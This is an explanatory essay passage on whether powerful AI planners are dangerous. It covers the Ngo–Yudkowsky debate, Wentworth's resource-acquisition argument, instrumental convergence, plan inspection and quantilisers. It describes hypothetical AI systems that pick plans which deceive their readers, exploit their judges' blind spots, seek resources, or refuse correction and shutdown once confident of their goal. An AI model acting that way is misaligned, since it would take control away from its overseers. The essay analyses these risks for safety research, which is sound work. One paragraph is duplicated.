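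Their main argument is that if prediction is what justifies attributing goals, and several attributions predict equally well, then there is no single fact about which goal a system has. Dennett called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but held that one can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance. Recent writers disagree about what follows for AI. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to treat AI systems as agents, this is good evidence that they really are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a thing's real nature.

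The second reading is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, where Dennett says that a system the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. But one can accept that the pattern is real without accepting that claim. Two observers who agree on the goal, the events and the language of the message will get the same number of bits, even if they disagree about minds.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings. They would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without assuming any mental states. That would be a good way to find dangerous behaviour, but it still requires the choice they object to, because anyone who calls a system persistent has to specify what it persists in doing.

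The argument is strongest when two goals both fit the behaviour seen so far. A friend who wants you to catch your flight will drive you to the airport, and so will a friend who wants you to move out of the spare room. You would learn more about which goal your friend has from what they did if the airline cancelled the flight.

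## A plan to cure cancer: whether the danger lies in the planner or the plan

Suppose an AI never acts, but writes a plan to cure cancer when you ask for one, and people read it before deciding whether to follow it. Writers on AI call such a system an *oracle*. A friend's goal matters when the friend is driving you to the airport, but an oracle only gives directions, so it may seem unimportant what its goal is, or whether it has one.

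Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, in online chats that Nate Soares moderated. Ngo thought people could build AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that any work powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world would need a dangerously strong search, whoever carried out the resulting plan. His usual example of such work was designing microscopic machines that copy themselves.

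### Why powerful plans might be dangerous

You can tell someone how to bake a cake by listing the steps. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer, so you have to describe the outcome instead. Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, suggest a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. If $a$ stands for the early actions, $s$ for the later state of the world and $G$ for success, a goal of this kind satisfies

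$$P(G \mid s, a) = P(G \mid s)$$

Once you know how things turned out, you learn nothing more about success from knowing what anyone did to get there.

Research on this scale also runs into obstacles that nobody has met before. A system can't have memorised a response to each one, because there could be any number of them. It has to work out new strategies as it goes, and a new strategy is good if it still leads to the outcome. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system able to do such research will behave roughly as if it chooses its actions for their results.

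Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, reconstructed a conversation with John Wentworth that goes a step further. (Raemon is the online name of Raymond Arnold.) Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer. It is astronomically long, and almost none of the plans would work.
2. Most of those that would work involve acquiring resources such as money, laboratories or influence, because these help with almost anything difficult.
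3. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with something people care about. It takes far more information to describe everything people care about than to describe a cure.
4. A search for a plan that works will therefore probably find a harmful one, unless something else guides the search.

A plan to test drugs on thousands of people without their consent might well find a cure sooner than a plan that waits for volunteers. If the goal is only to find a cure, it gives no reason to rank the second plan higher.

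The argument involves no agent. Raemon first thought the danger came from goal-pursuing parts that might form inside an AI, and Wentworth brought up the oracle to show that the same difficulty arises without them.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. Suppose you can press a button that ends a game at once, or walk into a room with three doors, each leading to a different outcome. A stranger who considers every ranking of the four outcomes equally likely would put the chance that your favourite is behind one of the doors at 75 per cent. With 99 doors, the chance is 99 per cent. In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues proved general theorems along these lines, and many people took them as evidence that capable AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off.

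The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Walking into the room keeps your options open, but it takes nothing away from anyone else. The count also treats all rankings as equally likely, whereas training favours some goals over others. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the theorems. They don't affect Wentworth's second step, which requires only that money and laboratories help with medical research.

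His third step is weaker, because it depends on what "most" means. One commenter pointed out that for every plan to build a powerful agent and hand it the problem, there is a much longer plan that lists what the agent would have done. The claim should therefore be about simple plans.

Another commenter noticed that the answer depends on what form a plan can take. If it has to be a recipe for a mixture to inject into patients, the mixture could in principle contain tiny machines that seize power and then research a cure, but that would be enormously more complicated than a drug. A bad plan would more likely be a poison that kills the patient along with the cancer. If the plan has to be a program running on a server, the program must gain some influence over the physical world before it can treat anybody, so seeking more influence would be a smaller addition to the plan.

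### Reading the plan first

Raemon saw two problems with the obvious safeguard of reading each plan and rejecting the harmful ones. People might not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and they might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* disagreed about how much the second problem matters. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of optimisation if one plan in a hundred is good, and about 33 if one in ten billion is. One of them, jsteinhardt, saw no great difference between these figures. If people can tell good plans from bad, he would train a network to imitate their judgements and use it to guide the search.

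Another commenter, habryka, replied that it might take ten hours to judge a single plan. If one plan in ten billion is good, people would need about 11 million years of judging to expect to find one. (His own figure of 100,000 years assumes one in a hundred million.) But jsteinhardt answered that people needn't wait for a good plan, because they can say which of two bad plans is better or which part of a plan is bad. Researchers had taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by comparing its attempts. He guessed that the true requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and still expected the obstacles to be cost and engineering. Habryka remained doubtful, since anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but building one that doesn't crash is very hard.

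Mistakes in judging plans are a more serious problem. Suppose people pass a harmful plan as safe one time in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for every good one, the good plans that pass will outnumber the harmful ones by 10,000 to 1. If there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one, a ratio Turner thought might still be too low, then $10^{44}$ harmful plans will pass for each good one. Checking again helps only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

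This arithmetic assumes that plans reach the judges at random. A search for the plan with the highest rating will do worse, because it favours plans that the judges overrate. In 2022 Turner argued that for this reason people shouldn't build agents that search for highly rated plans. He imagined a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version, the child comes to care about working hard. In another, he comes to care about finding plans that his idea of his mother would rate highly, so he prefers whichever plan would impress her most, even if it involves no work. The better he is at searching, the more of her blind spots he will find.

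Turner would therefore rather train a system to value the outcome itself, such as curing patients. That system could still misjudge which plans would cure them, but it would have a reason to correct its errors, unlike the second child, who has a reason to exploit his mother's. However, nobody knows how to make sure training produces a system like the first child.

There may also be no complete plan to read. Soares pointed out in the comments that research depends on what each experiment shows, so a plan that covered every possible result would be far too long to write. He thought an oracle would therefore do one of four things:

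- report that it found no plan;
- run out of time or memory;
- propose a plan that involves running some other reasoning system;
- give one step at a time, and ask to see what happened before giving the next.

The first two are useless. If the plan includes another reasoning system, people have to trust that system. If the oracle gives one step at a time, they have to trust the oracle, because they probably won't understand why each step is a good one. Soares allowed that cancer might be an exception, since very fast trial and error on a huge scale could perhaps find a cure.

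### Where the danger comes from

When Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans down, Yudkowsky asked why it would be any safer. If a system designs microscopic machines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person emails them. He also asked how the system would choose which plans to show people. If it picks plans that people will approve, it is still steering toward an outcome, which is their approval.

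Ngo then imagined giving a planner a description of a situation it isn't in. Its plan would achieve the goal in that situation, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be noticeably less dangerous, although training might not produce such a planner. He added that someone could turn it into the dangerous kind of system by describing the real world to it, without changing anything inside it.

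Ngo then imagined a planner that is given a description of a situation it isn't in. It produces a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation, without trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be noticeably less dangerous, although training might not produce it. He added that someone could turn it into the dangerous kind of system by describing the real world to it, without changing anything inside the planner.

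Later in the conversation, Ngo suggested asking for only a short, general description of a plan, which would leave less room for manipulating the people who carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a very safe program that prints "go save the world". That program is safe because it hasn't searched for a plan at all. If a short plan is valuable because it was hard to find, the system still had to do a great deal of searching.

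Soares tried to explain how a plan could be alarming whatever its source. A start-up plan that made almost anyone who followed it rich and admired would have to work in many circumstances. It would therefore have to describe how to notice competitors and respond to them, perhaps by working out their psychological weak points and putting pressure on them. Like Flint's building crew, the plan can get back on course after a disturbance. Soares compared it to a laser that must refocus in fog to hit a distant target. People who want to stop the plan or change its target are also a disturbance, but we would want the plan to correct for every disturbance except them.

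When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took up the discussion with Yudkowsky in November 2021, he took the claim to be that any plan powerful enough to build such machines is dangerous, no matter who wrote it. He considered this obviously false, since a planner with good motives could write a safe one. He asked whether a more intelligent Soares could write a plan for helping an alien civilisation while leaving the aliens free to correct it. Soares said he could, but wouldn't be motivated to.

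This cleared up much of the disagreement. Shah concluded that Yudkowsky had meant only that reading the plan adds little safety, because a planner with a bad goal would choose a plan that convinces its readers. Soares agreed that most of the problem would be solved if someone had a powerful planner that only produced plans open to human correction, but he thought the hard part was getting a powerful planner to aim for such plans.

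The danger of a powerful plan therefore depends on how the search ranked the plans it considered and on whether people can detect a bad one, not on the plan's power alone. Who carries out the plan makes little difference, unless carrying it out gives people a real chance to notice a mistake and stop. As with the outcome pump, harm can result even if no part of the system has harm as its goal.

### Ranking plans by more than their outcomes

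If the danger depends on how a system ranks plans, one could try ranking them by more than their outcomes. In Shah's summary, one of Ngo's suggestions was to build systems that aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to a human user. A deferential plan to cure cancer might require the user's approval before each trial, even if this delayed the cure.

Yudkowsky had said throughout that such systems are possible, but that he didn't expect the first very powerful systems to be like this. Training on all sorts of problems rewards whatever helps to solve them, and deference often gets in the way. He expected a system's problem-solving, but not its deference, to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous new ones.

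Shah thought this far from certain. He expected measures like Ngo's to raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to cause extinction. If a system only states its plans, for instance, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that the people following it don't realise where it leads. Raising that level might, he thought, be enough to let people get useful help from AI before it is reached. He also saw a fair chance that ordinary training would give systems goals good enough to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him to assume that things would go wrong unless someone could guarantee otherwise. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building rockets, which tend to explode unless engineers get everything right.

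Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argued in 2021 that an agent can have sensible preferences about more than future states of the world. This bears on the argument that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited through a loop of trades. Someone who pays to ride a Ferris wheel ends up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the ride. Byrnes suggested that an AI might likewise combine a preference for a future result with a preference for people staying in control along the way. He regarded this as a research direction, not a finished design.

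Ranking whole histories in this way brings back Hanson's objection, since any behaviour is the best possible according to some ranking of histories. This makes such rankings a poor way to discover a system's goal. The objection matters less for someone who is designing a system and has a particular ranking in mind.

A system can also be uncertain about its goal. Shah described one that tries to learn what people want, and so asks questions and avoids irreversible steps while it is unsure. Yudkowsky agreed that this was consistent with maximising expected utility. But once such a system is confident that it knows the goal, it has no reason to let anyone correct it or switch it off. That does no harm if it has learned the right goal, but if its starting assumptions led it to the wrong one, people have lost their chance to fix it.

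A commenter on Raemon's post observed that people's goals change with experience. If someone becomes a vegan at 31, it would be odd to say that they had always wanted to eat meat until 31 and avoid it afterwards. The commenter thought these changes might partly explain why people, who are much better at searching than any other animal, don't do more harm to each other by relentlessly pursuing fixed goals. He thought an AI produced by training might be similar, but he didn't consider the human case strong evidence that it would be.

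One can also leave the ranking alone and limit how hard the system searches. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor described a *quantiliser*, which starts from a baseline distribution of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as plans that human researchers might write. It ranks these by how well it expects them to work, then picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. Since the baseline would produce a plan from that fraction with probability $q$, the quantiliser applies $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimisation. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before, so

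$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of a baseline plan}$$

If $q$ is 1/1,000, the quantiliser applies about 10 bits of optimisation. If one baseline plan in a million would cause a disaster, the chance that the quantiliser picks such a plan is at most one in a thousand. A system that always picks the top-ranked plan offers no such guarantee, because that plan may be one of the disasters. The guarantee holds even if nobody can tell which plans are disastrous, which is an advantage over inspecting plans one by one.

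But the limit on harm gets looser as the task gets harder. If one baseline plan in a hundred would cure cancer, a quantiliser needs about 7 bits and can multiply the expected harm by at most 100. If one in ten billion would, it needs about 33 bits and could multiply the expected harm by up to ten billion. The guarantee is then worthless unless disasters are much rarer than one in ten billion among the baseline plans. Quantilising therefore works best when people's own plans are already nearly good enough.

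### The theorem-proving test

Ngo's clearest example of a powerful system without goals about the world was a hypothetical AI trained to prove theorems set by an opponent. He expected it to become far better than any human mathematician while having no goals outside mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that mathematicians pursue goals constantly, since they prove minor results on the way to major ones. The skills involved might carry over to other tasks, just as a system trained to drive red cars well could also drive blue ones.

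Even so, he conceded it was plausible that a system with a search like AlphaZero's could be superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent. If aliens promised to save the world in return for a proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, he would try building a system that memorised a vast number of shallow patterns and searched deeply.

He and Ngo identified three ways in which science is more dangerous than mathematics. People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The system has to form hypotheses about the real world. It also often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular consequences. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics, but less dangerous than one that did ordinary science.

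In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo asked where the argument from powerful plans stops working. He listed nine tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy, with proving the Riemann hypothesis third and curing cancer fifth. The argument has the same form for every task, but it fails for chess, since people have built superhuman chess programs without any trouble. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy. That left the question of what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

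Some readers answered that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous even when playing chess, since it might acquire more computers to be sure of winning, or drug the grandmaster. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking how much of an agent the first AI able to do each task would have to be. A commenter, Garrett Baker, gave the better answer that a chess program considers only positions on a board. People can therefore state its goal completely and check that everything it outputs is a chess move.

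In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof shows that AI can solve a problem this hard without a catastrophe, as Ngo expected. Yudkowsky had allowed for this too, so the proof doesn't settle which of them is right. It does count against the simpler view that a search becomes dangerous as soon as the problem is hard enough. Gillen and Barnett's examples of hard research include both the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Riemann result is a reason to treat mathematics separately from the other projects.

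We also can't tell from a proof whether the system that found it had goals about the world, or how easily it could have acted on them. A prover that could do nothing else would support Ngo's view that the ability can exist without an agent. The general-purpose models of late 2026 better fit Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars, since they do advanced mathematics and also work as agents on long software tasks.

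Curing cancer differs from proving a theorem in the ways he and Ngo identified. A computer can check every line of a formal proof without any information about the system that wrote it. To check a cancer treatment, someone has to make it and give it to patients, and some of its effects may take years to appear.
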